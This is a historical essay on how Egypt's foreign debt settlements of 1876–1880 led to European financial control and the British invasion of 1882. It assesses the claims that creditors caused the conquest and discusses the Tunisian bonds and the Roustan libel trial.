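The decree of 7 May 1876 had combined nearly all of Egypt's debts into one of £91 million. This suited the Paris banks, which held most of the short-term bills, better than British investors, who held the long-term bonds. Some of the older loans dated from years when Ismail's credit was still good, and their holders now had to share security with people who had lent at ruinous rates just before the default.

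In July the Corporation of Foreign Bondholders, which represented British investors, asked George Goschen to negotiate better terms. His banking house had arranged most of the Egyptian loans, so he was not neutral. He went to Cairo in October with Edmond Joubert, a director of a large Paris bank, and Ismail accepted their plan in a decree of 18 November. The Caisse was already six months old by then, although the Library of Congress's Country Studies credits Goschen and Joubert with founding it.

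Goschen and Joubert took the loans of 1864, 1865 and 1867 out of the unified debt, along with the debts on the ruling family's estates. They also created £17 million of preference stock, with a first claim on the railways and the port of Alexandria. This left a unified debt of £59 million.

The decree also created a board of two Englishmen, one Frenchman and two Egyptians, which took over the railways and the port. Two new controllers-general were to supervise the rest of the finances, an arrangement known as the Dual Control. The British controller watched over receipts, and the French one over spending and the public debt. The Caisse had only received money that was already pledged, whereas the controllers could inspect money entering and leaving the treasury. They did not yet decide policy, which remained with Ismail and his ministers.

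The French officials had stronger government backing than the British. They more or less openly represented their government, while Derby told Ismail that the British government had no objection to the British appointments but accepted no responsibility for them. Britain again declined to choose a commissioner for the Caisse, so Goschen privately nominated Baring, later Lord Cromer, who reached Egypt in March 1877. Cromer thought the difference in backing mattered less than it seemed, because the British officials could resign if Ismail ignored them, and their resignations would have strengthened hostile opinion of him abroad.

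### What the settlement cost

The unified debt of £59 million carried 6 per cent interest and a 1 per cent sinking fund, so it cost £4.13 million a year. The table also includes the other debts. The last two were under separate arrangements, and the calculation uses an assumed 5 per cent for them, which is probably too low.

| Debt after November 1876 | Capital | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Unified debt | £59.0m | £4.13m |
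| Preference stock, at 5 per cent | £17.0m | £0.85m |
| Debts on the family estates | £8.8m | £0.44m |
| Loans of 1864, 1865 and 1867 | £4.3m | £0.21m |
| Total | £89.1m | about £5.6m |

The settlement assumed a revenue of £10.5 million a year, of which debt payments would take 54 per cent. That would leave £4.9 million for all other spending, including the army, officials, canals and the tribute to the sultan. This was a much smaller share for debt than in 1875, when, by Lutsky's figures, interest and other loan charges took about 80 per cent of revenue.

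In practice Egypt paid more than this. In 1877 the government repaid £1.58 million of principal, while 1 per cent of the unified debt is only £0.59 million. The difference presumably went mostly to the three older loans. Including this difference brings the yearly cost to £6.6 million, or 63 per cent of expected revenue, which agrees with the Country Studies figure of more than 60 per cent by 1877.

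The expected revenue was also too high. Cromer notes that twenty years later, after years of careful administration, Egypt's revenue was still only about £11 million. For 1875 he repeats a reported figure of £10.8 million, but Bay gives £9.2 million. If Bay's figure is right, the creditors were taking 72 per cent of it. The taxes pledged to the unified debt were supposed to yield £4.8 million in the year to July 1877. They yielded £3.3 million, which did not cover the interest of £3.54 million, let alone the sinking fund.

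The sinking fund reduced the bonded debt with money the government needed for wages and bills. With £1.58 million, the government paid off bonds with a face value of £3.11 million, an average price of about £51 for every £100. At that price, redeeming a 6 per cent bond saved nearly 12 per cent a year on the money spent, an excellent return for a government with spare cash. Ismail's government had none, and it owed its employees many months of pay and its contractors for goods they had already delivered. Lord Vivian, the British consul-general, warned that these arrears were growing at least as fast as the sinking fund was reducing the bonded debt. In January 1877 the commissioners of the Caisse were paying their cashiers out of their own money, because they feared that unpaid men who handled large sums would be tempted to steal.

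Some of the contractors sued in the mixed courts and won, but the government did not pay them. Germany, as one of the powers that backed the courts, complained that Ismail was defying their judgments. The settlement was meant to bring order to the creditors' claims, but it had created a new group of creditors with unpaid court judgments and German support.

### The coupon of May 1878

The Nile flood of 1877 was exceptionally low, and by 1878 there was famine in Upper Egypt. Sir Alexander Baird, who helped with the relief work, described women and children walking from village to village to beg, and people eating refuse from the streets. About £2 million of interest on the unified debt fell due on 1 May 1878, but a month earlier the Caisse had only £500,000.

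According to Cromer, the commissioners thought Egypt should miss the payment. They knew the government could find the money only by collecting taxes in advance, which would ruin the peasants and do the bondholders no good in the long run. But many people in France believed that Ismail had hidden his wealth, and French residents of Alexandria asked in a petition where all the borrowed gold had gone. On 16 April the French government told Lord Salisbury, who had just replaced Derby, that Ismail could pay if he chose to. Salisbury joined France in pressing Ismail to pay. Cromer attributes this to Britain's need for French goodwill at the approaching Congress of Berlin.

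Ismail sent two notoriously harsh officials into the provinces, together with moneylenders who bought crops before the harvest. To pay a tax that was not yet due, some peasants sold grain for 50 piastres an *ardeb* (about five and a half bushels) and delivered it a month later, when it was worth 120. The last of the money reached the Caisse a few hours before the deadline. Many of the coins were still strung together because people had worn them as ornaments.

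Cromer was one of the commissioners, and his account flatters them. He says they discussed protesting against the payment but does not claim that they did so. Still, the letters he quotes support his main point, that the pressure came from Paris and then London. People who saw the tax collection at first hand were plausibly more willing to let Egypt default than ministers who heard only from bondholders.

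### Foreign experts and Egyptian figures

All these disputes depended on how much Egypt could pay, and nobody had reliable accounts. Labib (2020), in *The Unforeseen Path of Debt Imperialism*, studies how European experts and creditors tried to develop statistical and accounting tools to manage the debt. Labib argues that they developed their methods partly in Egypt, where technical debates became part of political struggles among several groups, rather than only bringing finished methods from Europe. These methods later influenced financial control in other countries.

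Goschen relied on the only railway figures available, which put net receipts at £900,000 a year, just enough to cover the £850,000 of interest on the preference stock. Officials later found that about £300,000 of this did not exist. The railway charged the government for moving troops and for special trains that Ismail's family and friends ordered. The passengers signed a slip called a *ragaa*, the clerks entered the fare as income, and nobody paid. True receipts of £600,000 fell £250,000 short of the interest, before counting any income from the port.

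The foreigners depended heavily on local officials, since they could do little more than check figures that Egyptians gave them. Cromer admits that he spoke no Arabic and was in Egypt for some time before he realised how little he understood. Vivian reported that Goschen and Joubert had discovered false accounts and concealed sources of revenue. They could not tell what the true figures were, so Goschen regarded any settlement as provisional. The finance minister, Ismail Sadiq, may have known them better than anyone. He boasted of having extracted £15 million from the country in a single year. But he went into exile in November 1876, the month of the settlement, and died soon afterwards. Cromer had no doubt that he was murdered on a Nile boat.

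Gerald Fitzgerald, a British official, gradually reorganised the accounts department. His work was useful to any government that wanted to run Egypt honestly, but it also let the creditors work out how much they could demand. Ismail therefore had good reason to resist a full investigation.

### The commission of inquiry and the European ministers

In early 1878 Ismail offered an inquiry into part of his finances, but the commissioners of the Caisse refused to take part until he agreed to a full one. The commission of inquiry could question any Egyptian official and demand any record. Sharif Pasha, the minister of justice, refused to appear before it, which made him popular.

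The commission blamed Egypt's bad finances on arbitrary taxation, the lack of a proper budget, the unequal distribution of land and irrigation water, and forced labour on Khedive Ismail's estates. Ismail and his family held about a fifth of the country's arable land. Most of this criticism was fair, and peasants would have agreed with much of it. The commission also concluded from it that Ismail's personal rule was the underlying cause, and that the creditors would not be safe until it ended.

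Ismail accepted the commission's terms later in the year and appointed Nubar Pasha prime minister of a cabinet that was to govern independently of him. Rivers Wilson, a British Treasury official and a leading member of the inquiry, became minister of finance, and de Blignières, the French commissioner of the Caisse, became minister of public works. Ismail also surrendered family estates to the state as security for a new Rothschild loan of £8.5 million. A separate commission of an Englishman, a Frenchman and an Egyptian ran these estates.

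Under the Dual Control, Europeans had supervised a government that Ismail still ran. Now a British minister drew up the financial plans and decided which creditors, soldiers and officials to pay. The new ministers appointed many Europeans at high salaries, including thirty British officers in the land survey. The ministers were supposed to be responsible, but it was far from clear to whom. The Chamber of Notables, an advisory assembly mainly of landowners that Ismail had founded in 1866, soon claimed that they should answer to it.

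### Officers, landowners and the fall of Ismail

The European ministers made their first serious mistake in February 1879, when they decided to remove 2,500 army officers from active service to save money. Country Studies says the government put these officers on half-pay, while Lutsky says it discharged them and halved the salaries of the rest. The officers were already owed months of wages. On 18 February a crowd of them dragged Nubar and Wilson from their carriages and held them in the finance ministry. Ismail came and ordered the crowd to leave. When the officers refused, he told his troops to fire, and the troops shot into the air.

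Many Europeans suspected that Ismail had arranged the affair, and he did benefit from it. His son Tewfik replaced Nubar. The government reinstated the officers and, to pay what it owed them, borrowed another £400,000 from the Rothschilds, so a measure meant to save money added to the debt. Britain and France accepted Nubar's departure, but insisted that Ismail stay away from cabinet meetings and that Wilson and de Blignières be able to veto any proposal. Formal European control went no further than this before the conquest.

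Wilson then turned to the landowners. He proposed to cancel the permanent tax exemption that they had bought under the *Mukabala*. By Lutsky's figures, the landowners had paid £15.7 million. The government would acknowledge £9.5 million of this and pay them back about £150,000 a year for fifty years, while they paid an extra £1.15 million a year in tax. At an interest rate of 5 per cent, fifty years of such payments are worth:

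0.15 × [1 − 1.05^−50] / 0.05 = £2.7 million

The landowners would thus recover about a sixth of what they had paid. The same plan cut interest on the unified debt from 6 to 5 per cent, so Lutsky goes too far in claiming that Wilson thought it wrong to ask creditors for sacrifices. But the cut would have cost the foreign bondholders £0.59 million a year, less than the £1 million a year that cancelling the *Mukabala* would have cost Egyptian landowners. The landowners had paid the money even if, as Cromer writes, Ismail's government had never meant to keep the bargain and had planned to recover the lost tax in some other form.

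The Chamber had been criticising the European ministers since its session opened in January. When Ismail ordered it to dissolve, its members refused, saying they represented the nation. On 29 March they rejected the ministers' plan to declare Egypt bankrupt. On 7 April Ismail called the foreign diplomats and Egyptian notables to his palace, announced that the country wanted a purely Egyptian cabinet responsible to the Chamber, and dismissed the European ministers. Sharif formed the new government.

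Sharif's government published a financial plan on 22 April that also temporarily reduced interest on the unified debt to 5 per cent. The two sides agreed on this reduction but differed over the *Mukabala*, which the new government kept, and over who should control the finances. Sharif's ministers dismissed a number of European officials, planned an army of 60,000 men and began to draft a constitution. Bondholders understandably doubted that this government would pay them 5 per cent for long, since it gave up tax revenue and proposed to spend more on the army.

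Salisbury warned Ismail on 25 April that Britain and France would consider themselves free to act if he went on refusing European ministers. He still refused. In May Germany and Austria protested against the new plan, and German creditors challenged it in the mixed courts. On 19 June Britain and France told Ismail to abdicate in favour of Tewfik. They offered him a pension if he agreed and threatened to go to the sultan if he did not.

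Ismail appealed to the sultan. Bay recounts that he had paid large bribes in Constantinople for an 1873 decree that widened his powers, and he may have expected protection. But the sultan feared conflict with the European powers. On 26 June 1879 a telegram addressed to "the ex-khedive Ismail" arrived in Cairo. The powers had removed him without sending troops, by using the Ottoman authority that his family had spent decades trying to escape. In August the sultan cancelled the 1873 decree, so Egypt again needed his permission for foreign loans. He also limited its army to 18,000 men.

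### The controllers return

Tewfik rejected Sharif's constitution and appointed Riaz Pasha as prime minister. Lutsky dates the return of the Dual Control to 4 September 1879, while Tunçer cites a decree of 10 November. The earlier date may refer to the decision to restore the controllers and the later one to the definition of their powers. Baring and de Blignières became the two controllers.

The restored controllers could sit in the cabinet and advise it, but they had no vote and ran no department, which made them less conspicuous than Wilson had been. They were still stronger than the controllers of 1876, because they represented the British and French governments as well as the bondholders and supervised the whole administration. Britain had thus accepted the official role that Derby had refused three years earlier. Lutsky quotes Baring's admission that Riaz trusted him enough to sign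 documents without reading them.

Even so, by the end of 1879 the government had paid only two-thirds of the next coupon on the unified debt and none of the tribute to the sultan. In January 1880 it finally abolished the *Mukabala*. It also replaced taxes in kind with money taxes and set new payment dates. Cromer and Lutsky disagree about how Egyptians experienced these changes. Cromer wrote of reform and returning confidence, while Lutsky wrote of a new salt monopoly and more floggings. Both may be right, since fixed payment dates help a peasant sell his crop at a fair price but don't help one who cannot pay the tax.

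### What the Law of Liquidation left to the government

The controllers decided that Egypt could not meet its obligations and proposed another commission, with members from Britain, France, Italy, Austria and Germany. Wilson presided over the commission, and its work became the Law of Liquidation of 17 July 1880.

The law put the total debt at £98 million, £7 million more than in May 1876. The Rothschild loan more than accounts for the increase. Creditors who had not accepted earlier settlements had been able to sue for full payment in the mixed courts, which encouraged everyone to hold out. The new law bound them all. It divided the floating debt into three classes. The government paid the first class in full, paid the second class half in cash and half in preference stock, and made individual agreements with creditors in the third.

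Interest on the unified debt fell to 4 per cent. On £59 million this came to £2.36 million a year, compared with £4.13 million under the 1876 settlement, so the government saved nearly £1.8 million a year. The bondholders lost a third of their interest. In this respect the law was a substantial concession, and much more realistic than anything Goschen had negotiated.

The law also divided revenue between the Caisse, which received the assigned revenues, and the government, which paid for the administration from what remained. Country Studies says that the law limited Egypt to 50 per cent of its revenue. Lutsky likewise puts the government's share of the £8.5 million budget for 1880 at half, or £4.25 million. But he also quotes Cromer's judgment that the law mortgaged 66 per cent to the creditors, which would have left the government only £2.9 million of the same budget, over £1.3 million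 less. Cromer may have counted everything that served as security for a loan, including the railways and the surrendered estates, while the 50 per cent figure may cover only the general budget, but this is a guess.

The rules for good years resembled those of Tunisia's settlement of 1870, and their flaw is less in doubt. When the assigned revenues brought in more than the interest, as they often did, the Caisse had to spend the surplus on redeeming bonds. History Weblog's *Great Britain Expands Control of Egypt* (2018), which reproduces an older history, describes an administration badly short of money while bondholders did well. If assigned revenues of £4.25 million rose by 10 per cent, the extra £425,000 would go to the debt, even if the army was unpaid and the canals needed repair. The government could get around this rule only by collecting more from the other taxes or by spending less,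 and soldiers and officials had already shown their opposition to spending cuts.

### Urabi and the Chamber's budget

Tunçer describes the opposition as a coalition of groups with separate complaints. Landowners had lost the *Mukabala*, faced higher taxes and feared losing their land to creditors under an 1876 mortgage law. Egyptian officials saw Europeans taking civil service posts. Cuts in military spending had hurt army officers. Religious scholars objected to Christian rule and the legal changes it brought. These groups had little in common, and a large landowner was as likely as a European to oppress a peasant. But European control gave them a shared opponent, because the same small group of foreigners was now responsible for the tax demands, missing salaries and lost promotions.

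Of the Egyptians with grievances, army officers had the most power to act. Since 1854 the sons of village notables had been able to rise as far as colonel, but men from the old Turkish-speaking elite, known as Circassians, kept the highest ranks. Colonel Ahmad Urabi, a peasant's son who had studied at al-Azhar, the mosque university in Cairo, belonged to a secret society of Egyptian officers founded in 1876. At first its members wanted equal treatment in the army. Resentment of the Circassians was older than the Dual Control, so the debt does not explain the whole movement. But because the budget was limited and the army was shrinking, each Circassian's promotion did more harm to Egyptian officers' prospects.

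In January 1881 the officers petitioned Riaz. They mutinied on 1 February, forcing the dismissal of the war minister, and again on 9 September, bringing down the whole ministry. During the year they joined with Sharif's supporters among the notables. Sharif reluctantly returned as prime minister, and according to Cromer he supported the European control. At this stage the nationalists in office were not trying to stop payment of the debt. Cromer thought that Urabi was already the real ruler of Egypt and acted out of fear, presumably of what would happen to a mutineer who lost power.

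The break came around the turn of the year, when the Chamber claimed the right to vote on the budget. The Law of Liquidation had already assigned the creditors their revenues, so in practice the vote would have concerned only the government's own share, which paid for the army and the officials. This was a modest demand for a parliament, but the controllers supervised that money and could hardly keep their authority if the Chamber could overrule them. France and Britain instructed their consuls-general to oppose the claim.

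In January 1882, shortly before this dispute peaked, the two governments sent a joint note supporting Tewfik, which turned opinion against the moderates. The Chamber demanded a new ministry, and one took office in February with Urabi as minister of war. De Blignières resigned as controller. Since 1876 the creditors' representatives had gained power each time a settlement failed, but each gain had depended on a Khedive who would sign the decree. Tewfik was still willing to sign, but he could no longer make his army obey.

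### Alexandria and Tel el-Kebir

In May Britain and France sent warships to Alexandria. They demanded that the ministry resign, that Urabi leave Egypt for a time, and that his two closest colleagues withdraw to the interior. The ministers resigned but Urabi refused to go, and Tewfik had to reinstate him.

Accounts of the next two months disagree about the order of events. Tunçer writes that the powers held a conference in Istanbul in June 1882 after the British had intervened. This cannot be right, because the British fleet did not open fire until July. Cromer, who had access to the archives of the Foreign Office, gives a sequence that fits the other evidence:

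1. The powers discussed a conference, and the sultan sent envoys to Egypt.
2. Riots broke out in Alexandria in June, with considerable loss of life among both Europeans and Egyptians.
3. The conference met later in June.
4. The British admiral demanded that the Egyptians stop building gun batteries at Alexandria.
5. The French declined to take part in an attack, and their squadron withdrew.
6. The British bombarded the city in July. The defenders then abandoned it and much of it burned.

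The riots came after the fleet had arrived and the powers had demanded Urabi's removal, so the ships were not sent in response to the massacre of Europeans. The powers met at the conference to try to settle the crisis before anyone used force, but they failed to agree. They hoped the sultan would send troops, but he at first boycotted the conference. The admiral said his immediate reason for attacking was that the batteries threatened his ships. He did not mention the debt, though his government had been defending the financial settlement in Cairo for three years.

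British marines occupied the burnt city, and Tewfik placed himself under their protection. He declared Urabi a rebel. Urabi replied with a ruling from three scholars of al-Azhar that deposed Tewfik as a traitor, and he ordered general conscription. For some weeks Egypt had two governments, with Tewfik's authority limited to the area within the British lines around Alexandria while Urabi held Cairo and the provinces.

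The invasion proper began in August. Britain had asked France and Italy to join it and had negotiated with the sultan, but it fought alone. Sir Garnet Wolseley landed about 20,000 men in the Suez Canal zone, which let him approach Cairo from the east. On 13 September he routed Urabi's army at Tel el-Kebir, and his troops then took Cairo. An Egyptian court sentenced Urabi to death, but the British had the sentence changed to exile in Ceylon.

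Tewfik regained his throne, but British advisers moved into the ministries and the British consul-general had final authority. Within a few months Britain had abolished the Dual Control, which removed the French controller from the government, but it could not abolish the Caisse, where France still had a commissioner. The law of 1880 also remained in force.

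## The case that debt was an instrument of conquest

Critics blamed creditors for both conquests during the fighting itself. Henri Rochefort, a radical editor in Paris, denounced the Tunisian expedition of 1881 from the start as a stock-exchange affair. In July 1882, when the House of Commons debated money for the war in Egypt, a member went through the old loan contracts to show how little of each loan had reached Cairo. *The Victorians and Africa* (Hopkins, 1986) traces most modern ideas about the causes of imperialism to the public argument over Egypt that year.

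The accusation usually conflates three claims. The first is that lenders lent money or pressed for payment in order to bring about an occupation. The second, looser claim is that governments conquered to serve lenders' interests, whether or not any lender asked for troops. The third is only that debt made conquest likely, whatever anyone's motives, by weakening the state and setting its people against the foreigners who controlled its revenue.

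These claims need different evidence. If there was a plan, letters or dealings from before the invasion should show it. If interests moved a government, there should be a link between the creditors and the ministers who sent the troops, and some sign that those ministers would not have sent troops otherwise. The claim about conditions requires only a chain of events from the debt to the crisis, so someone who thinks British ministers cared about nothing but the Suez Canal can still accept it.

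### From Blunt to Hopkins

The English poet Wilfrid Scawen Blunt knew Urabi and took his side. Yıldızeli (2019), in *An Analysis of the British Invasion of Egypt (1882)*, quotes a letter in which Blunt told Gladstone, the prime minister, that the government had "allowed itself to be deceived by its agents". Blunt wrote that Egypt was still willing to be Britain's ally and to protect its road to India. He put his case to a wider public in *Secret History of the English Occupation of Egypt* (Blunt, 1922), a personal narrative first published in 1907.

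In *Imperialism* (1902), the economist J. A. Hobson put more weight on the bondholders' money and political influence. He called finance the "governor of the imperial engine", meaning that financiers steered an enthusiasm for empire that soldiers, missionaries and traders supplied. Both men believed that creditors' interests had moved the British government, but neither man's argument depended on the loans having been part of a plan for conquest.

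Rosa Luxemburg, the Polish-German Marxist, used Egypt as an example in the chapter on international loans in *The Accumulation of Capital* (1913). She argued that capitalism could keep growing only by drawing in economies that were not yet capitalist, and that loans were one way of doing this. European investors lent to the Khedive, who spent the money on European machinery, railways and canals. He then taxed the peasants to pay the interest and made them work on his projects. The peasants therefore paid for both European industry's orders and European investors' income. In her view, the occupation completed this process. She called imperialism "the political expression of the accumulation of capital", so her argument does not require any individual banker to have wanted a war.

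One objection is that much of the later borrowing bought no machinery, because it went to pay interest on earlier loans. Luxemburg knew this and thought it made little difference, since the peasants' taxes became European capital either way. A harder problem is that her theory explains why Europeans wanted this income but not why they needed to occupy Egypt to get it. Between 1876 and 1881, the Caisse and the controllers were already turning Egyptian taxes into European income without an army.

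Later Marxists blamed particular groups more directly. Lutsky writes that in eleven years British banks "contrived to saddle Egypt" with about £68 million of debt for £46 million in cash. This accuses the banks of deliberate overcharging, which is much easier to support than planned conquest. Newbold (1922) blamed industry. Between 1874 and 1883 the price of iron rails fell by half, from £9 18s. 2d. a ton to £5, and steel rails fell even further. A slump of that size might well have made manufacturers want secure markets abroad, but it cannot explain the lending, because Egypt had signed its big loan contracts by 1873.

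Hopkins (1988), in *British Imperialism*, rejects the industrial version for another reason. Marxist writers used "finance capital" to mean a merger of banks and industry, but the two had few connections in Britain before 1914. He thinks the men who mattered were what he calls gentlemanly capitalists: bankers, merchants and investors in the south of England who had the same social background as ministers and senior officials. He argues that they had no need to hide, because they were close to the government or already in it, and the government openly asked for their views. This is nearly the opposite of a cartoon reprinted in the essay, which shows a bondholder behind a screen, manipulating Lord Salisbury.

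In his 1986 article Hopkins applied this approach to Egypt. Robinson and Gallagher had argued in the 1960s that Britain occupied Egypt reluctantly, to protect the canal from Egyptian disorder. Hopkins replied that the causes lay in Britain, whose interests in Egypt were large and growing, and that both Conservative and Liberal governments had defended those interests since the default of 1876. He presented this explanation as avoiding determinism. Some recent historians put the point more bluntly. Jakes writes in *Egypt's Occupation* that British forces invaded "to secure payment on Egypt's crippling foreign debts" and to crush the movement for a constitution and control of the budget.

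### Bankers, bondholders and the idea of a plan

The member who went through the loan contracts in July 1882 had good material. According to Hansard, he told the Commons that £9 million of what the Egyptian treasury received from the 1873 loan was not even money. The contractors had bought up Egypt's own short-term bonds, some for as little as 63 per cent of face value, and had handed them to the treasury as the equivalent of cash at 93 per cent. If they bought every bond at the lowest price, this earned them:

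9.0 × (0.93 − 0.63) = £2.7 million

That came on top of the commission. The loan was as bad as critics said, and Parliament knew about it while British troops were preparing to invade. But these profits also count against the idea of a plan. A banker who had sold the bonds to the public and kept his margin had already made his money. He stood to gain if Egypt borrowed again, and he had no reason to want an expensive war to protect bonds that other people now owned. Hansard records that two years after the conquest, a member asked whether Goschen's firm and others should refund the excess margins on their loans.

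Unlike the bankers, the bondholders depended on Egypt's future payments. They were effectively organised through the Corporation of Foreign Bondholders, which usually put pressure on defaulting governments by keeping them from raising new loans in London. The settlement that Goschen negotiated for it in 1876 gave the bondholders most of what an occupation could have given them, at almost no cost. They also had reason to fear a war in Egypt, because Egyptian taxes paid their interest.

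The creditors did not act together either. The holders of long-term bonds fought the Paris banks over the settlement of May 1876, and Shaw's *Egyptian finances in the nineteenth century* describes how bondholders later protested over the security for the Rothschild loan of 1878. After the settlement of 1880, many French investors sold their unified bonds in London. British buyers may have hoped that their government would one day send an army, but they hardly needed that hope to justify buying, because the bonds paid 4 per cent under a law that five European powers had helped to draft.

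### What Britain had at stake

The most useful figures for the claim that creditors' interests moved the British government come from a history of British imperialism by Peter Cain and A. G. Hopkins. *Cash was king* (Oakeshott, 1993), a review of that book, quotes its passage on Gladstone. An unsigned account of the Egyptian crisis on Weapons and Warfare, a military history website, contains the same passage and probably comes from the same book.

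By this account, British investors held more than half of Egypt's public debt in 1873. Short-term loans over the next few years temporarily raised the French share, but the long-term debt remained largely British. In 1880 Britain took 80 per cent of Egypt's exports and supplied 44 per cent of its imports. These trade figures are less impressive than they look, because they measure how much Egypt depended on Britain. Britain's dependence on Egypt would be better measured by Egypt's share of British trade, which must have been far smaller. Any Egyptian government would also have wanted to keep selling cotton to Lancashire, since it had few other ways to pay its debts.

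The British state had money in Egypt too. It owned 176,602 Suez Canal shares, which had cost about £23 each. According to Hansard, Gladstone gave their value in March 1881 as about £78. On paper the taxpayer had therefore made:

176,602 × (78 − 23) = £9.7 million

The shares would pay the British government no dividends until the 1890s, and until then Egypt owed it 5 per cent a year on the purchase price, which made the Treasury one of the Khedive's creditors. Britain had also guaranteed repayment of loans made to the Ottoman Empire in the 1850s, and Egypt's tribute to the sultan was part of the security for those loans. An Egyptian default could therefore cost the British government money directly, whatever happened to private bondholders.

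However, Lord Derby refused in 1876 to choose a commissioner for the Caisse. The Weapons and Warfare account favours an economic explanation, but it also says that governments disliked guaranteeing private investments because they feared giving City speculators unlimited financial backing. Britain sent no army to help British holders of Ottoman bonds when the sultan defaulted in 1875. It is hard to see why bondholders succeeded only in Egypt if they could order an invasion.

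But Derby's refusal is evidence of British policy in 1876, which soon changed. His own government gave Goschen semi-official support that autumn. In 1878 Salisbury joined France in pressing for payment of the May coupon, and in 1879 the two governments had the Khedive deposed. According to Weapons and Warfare, Britain came very close to military action that year, before Gladstone took office and before Urabi was a national figure. The Law of Liquidation in 1880 then committed the British government to a particular division of Egypt's revenue. For those four years, the claim that creditors' interests led governments to demand money, appoint officials and remove a ruler is well supported.

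The claim is harder to extend to the invasion. Early in 1882 Egypt was keeping to the settlement, and the Chamber was asking for a vote only on revenue that the creditors did not receive. If Britain invaded to secure payment, as Jakes writes, its ministers must have believed that payment was in danger despite this. Reports from British officials in Cairo may well have led them to believe it.

### Reports from Cairo

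Auckland Colvin, who had replaced Baring, was the British controller-general in 1882. *The 'Men on the Spot' and the English Occupation of Egypt* (Schölch, 1976) presents him as the driving force behind the consul-general, Edward Malet, and Malet as too weak to have a policy of his own. Colvin was also the Egyptian correspondent of the *Pall Mall Gazette*, a London newspaper, so he helped decide what British readers learned about the Egyptians who opposed his supervision of their country's finances. The *Dictionary of National Biography* later credited him for this, saying that he had "forced the reluctant hands of Gladstone's government".

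Malet's letters give some idea of how reliable these reports were. On 17 May 1882 he assured the foreign secretary, Lord Granville, that the university, the Chamber and the nation all longed to be free of a military despotism. On 17 October, after Urabi had been defeated and imprisoned, Malet called him the acknowledged leader of the people against armed Christian intervention. The bombardment and invasion between the two letters may have won Urabi much of that support. Still, if Malet was right in October, his government had gone to war with a much more popular movement than the one he had described in May.

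Blunt's complaint about deceitful agents therefore holds up better than the charge against the bondholders. Colvin, who came from a family of Calcutta and London merchants and had spent his career in the Indian civil service, was not a lender. He had his office and his idea of sound government to defend. But his post, which existed only because Egypt had defaulted on its debt, put a capable and hostile official inside the Egyptian government, and British ministers relied on him when they judged whether that government could be trusted.

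Afterwards, British officials controlled the official story almost completely. Jakes describes how Cromer stopped his subordinates from airing disagreements and, after leaving Egypt in 1907, ordered the consulate staff to burn his papers. The lack of financial motives in the official record is therefore weak evidence that nobody had them. But we also can't assume that the burnt papers contained proof of such motives.

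### Gladstone's Egyptian bonds

Gladstone, the prime minister who ordered the invasion, had 37 per cent of his investments in Egyptian stock in 1882, according to the passage that Oakeshott quotes. This is the best-known fact in the argument, and by modern standards it was a glaring conflict of interest. Cain and Hopkins suggest only that he was likely to see the creditors' point of view clearly if someone could present it to him as a matter of principle. They do not accuse him of "crude self-interest".

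Gladstone's public record does not suggest that his bonds guided his policy on Egypt. In 1877 he published an article against taking the country, which he called "the almost certain egg of a great African Empire" (Mowat 1973, *From Liberalism to Imperialism*). He also pointed out that ships could still reach India round the Cape. *The British Invasion of Egypt, 1882*, a student essay published by E-International Relations, cites Schölch's finding that Gladstone was still speaking in Parliament against sending troops on 26 June 1882, about two weeks before the fleet opened fire. He presumably owned much the same bonds in June as in July, so they cannot explain why he gave way in July.

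Gladstone's Egyptian investments could still have made him easier to persuade, though there is no way to tell. The Weapons and Warfare account says that a group in his government, led by Lord Hartington and Sir Charles Dilke, outmanoeuvred him. They wanted to replace the Dual Control with British supremacy and to show voters that Liberals could be as patriotic as Conservatives.

A better test would be whether ministers and members who owned Egyptian bonds were more willing to intervene than those who did not. Oakeshott's review gives a figure only for Gladstone, and one man's holdings cannot settle the question. The other well-documented connection is that of Goschen, who sat in the Commons and whose family's firm had issued many of the loans, but he was not in the cabinet in 1882. Disraeli's Conservatives had also been ready to use force in 1879, and Yıldızeli finds that the canal, the bondholders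 and national prestige united the two parties. If both parties would have acted in much the same way, Gladstone's bonds explain very little about the decision to intervene.

Hopkins's broader version of the argument is most convincing here. As Oakeshott summarises Cain and Hopkins, British policy aimed mainly to preserve a system of international finance centred on London, and the interests of particular bondholders came second. A minister who owned no bonds could still defend that system if he believed, as most ministers did, that governments should pay their debts and that Britain would suffer if they stopped. This explains better than private greed does why the policy survived a change of government.

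The argument that Britain was defending the system is also much harder to disprove, because it can explain both sending troops and leaving the Ottoman bondholders to negotiate, which may have been a cheaper defence. Hopkins shows convincingly that economic interests made Egypt important to Britain. Those interests do not explain why Britain invaded in the summer of 1882 rather than in 1876 or 1879, when its bondholders were worse off. The timing has to be explained by the events in Egypt, which Hopkins calls symptoms.

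### The Tunisian bonds and the Roustan trial

In Tunisia the accusation was more specific, and a court heard it. Théodore Roustan was France's representative in Tunis before and during the invasion. Rochefort wrote in his newspaper, *L'Intransigeant*, that Roustan was corrupt and had speculated in Tunisian bonds with important men in Paris, among them Léon Gambetta, the leading republican politician. He said they had used the threat of war to drive the price down, bought the bonds cheaply, and then driven the price up again by having France intervene. Gambetta, who became prime minister in November 1881, insisted that Roustan sue for libel. The trial lasted three days, according to a report from London in Papers Past, an archive of New Zealand newspapers.

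According to The Spectator's *News of the Week* for 17 December 1881, Rochefort defended his article as true, although his lawyer withdrew Gambetta's name during the trial. Two former foreign ministers, Barthélemy-Saint-Hilaire and Waddington, testified that Roustan was honest and still poor. Other witnesses described his friendship with the Mussali family, who took money for their influence over him and were believed to sell official posts, French protection and even policies. The court heard letters in which Madame Mussali complained that a bribe had gone to her husband instead of to her. The jury acquitted Rochefort, and Roustan had to pay the costs.

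Parisians were astonished, because the authorities had carefully picked jurors with moderate views. The Spectator concluded that the jury believed the expedition had a corrupt financial motive, even if Rochefort had some details wrong. The paper agreed and wrote that nobody doubted it, but thought Roustan himself had probably taken nothing, since he was poor.

The verdict proves less than that, because the evidence The Spectator describes was about people selling favours in Tunis. It showed that Roustan kept corrupt company, which was enough to discredit him, but it did not show who had bought Tunisian bonds or that any buyer had influenced the decision to invade. The bonds had fallen and then risen, as Rochefort said, but they would have done so even without a conspiracy. Bonds usually fall when war threatens the country that issued them, and these had an obvious reason to recover once France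 had promised in the Treaty of Bardo to protect creditors' rights.

Enough money was at stake to tempt people. Tunisia's unified debt consisted of 250,000 bonds, so every rise of 100 francs in the price of a bond was worth 25 million francs to the holders. Men with advance knowledge of the invasion could have made a fortune, and some probably did, but that doesn't show that they caused it. The largest gain also depended on the French guarantee of the debt, which came two years later and which nobody could have counted on in the spring of 1881. And the holders included the Italian and British protégés who had lent to the Bey in Tunis, so a war to raise the price would have enriched many of France's rivals.

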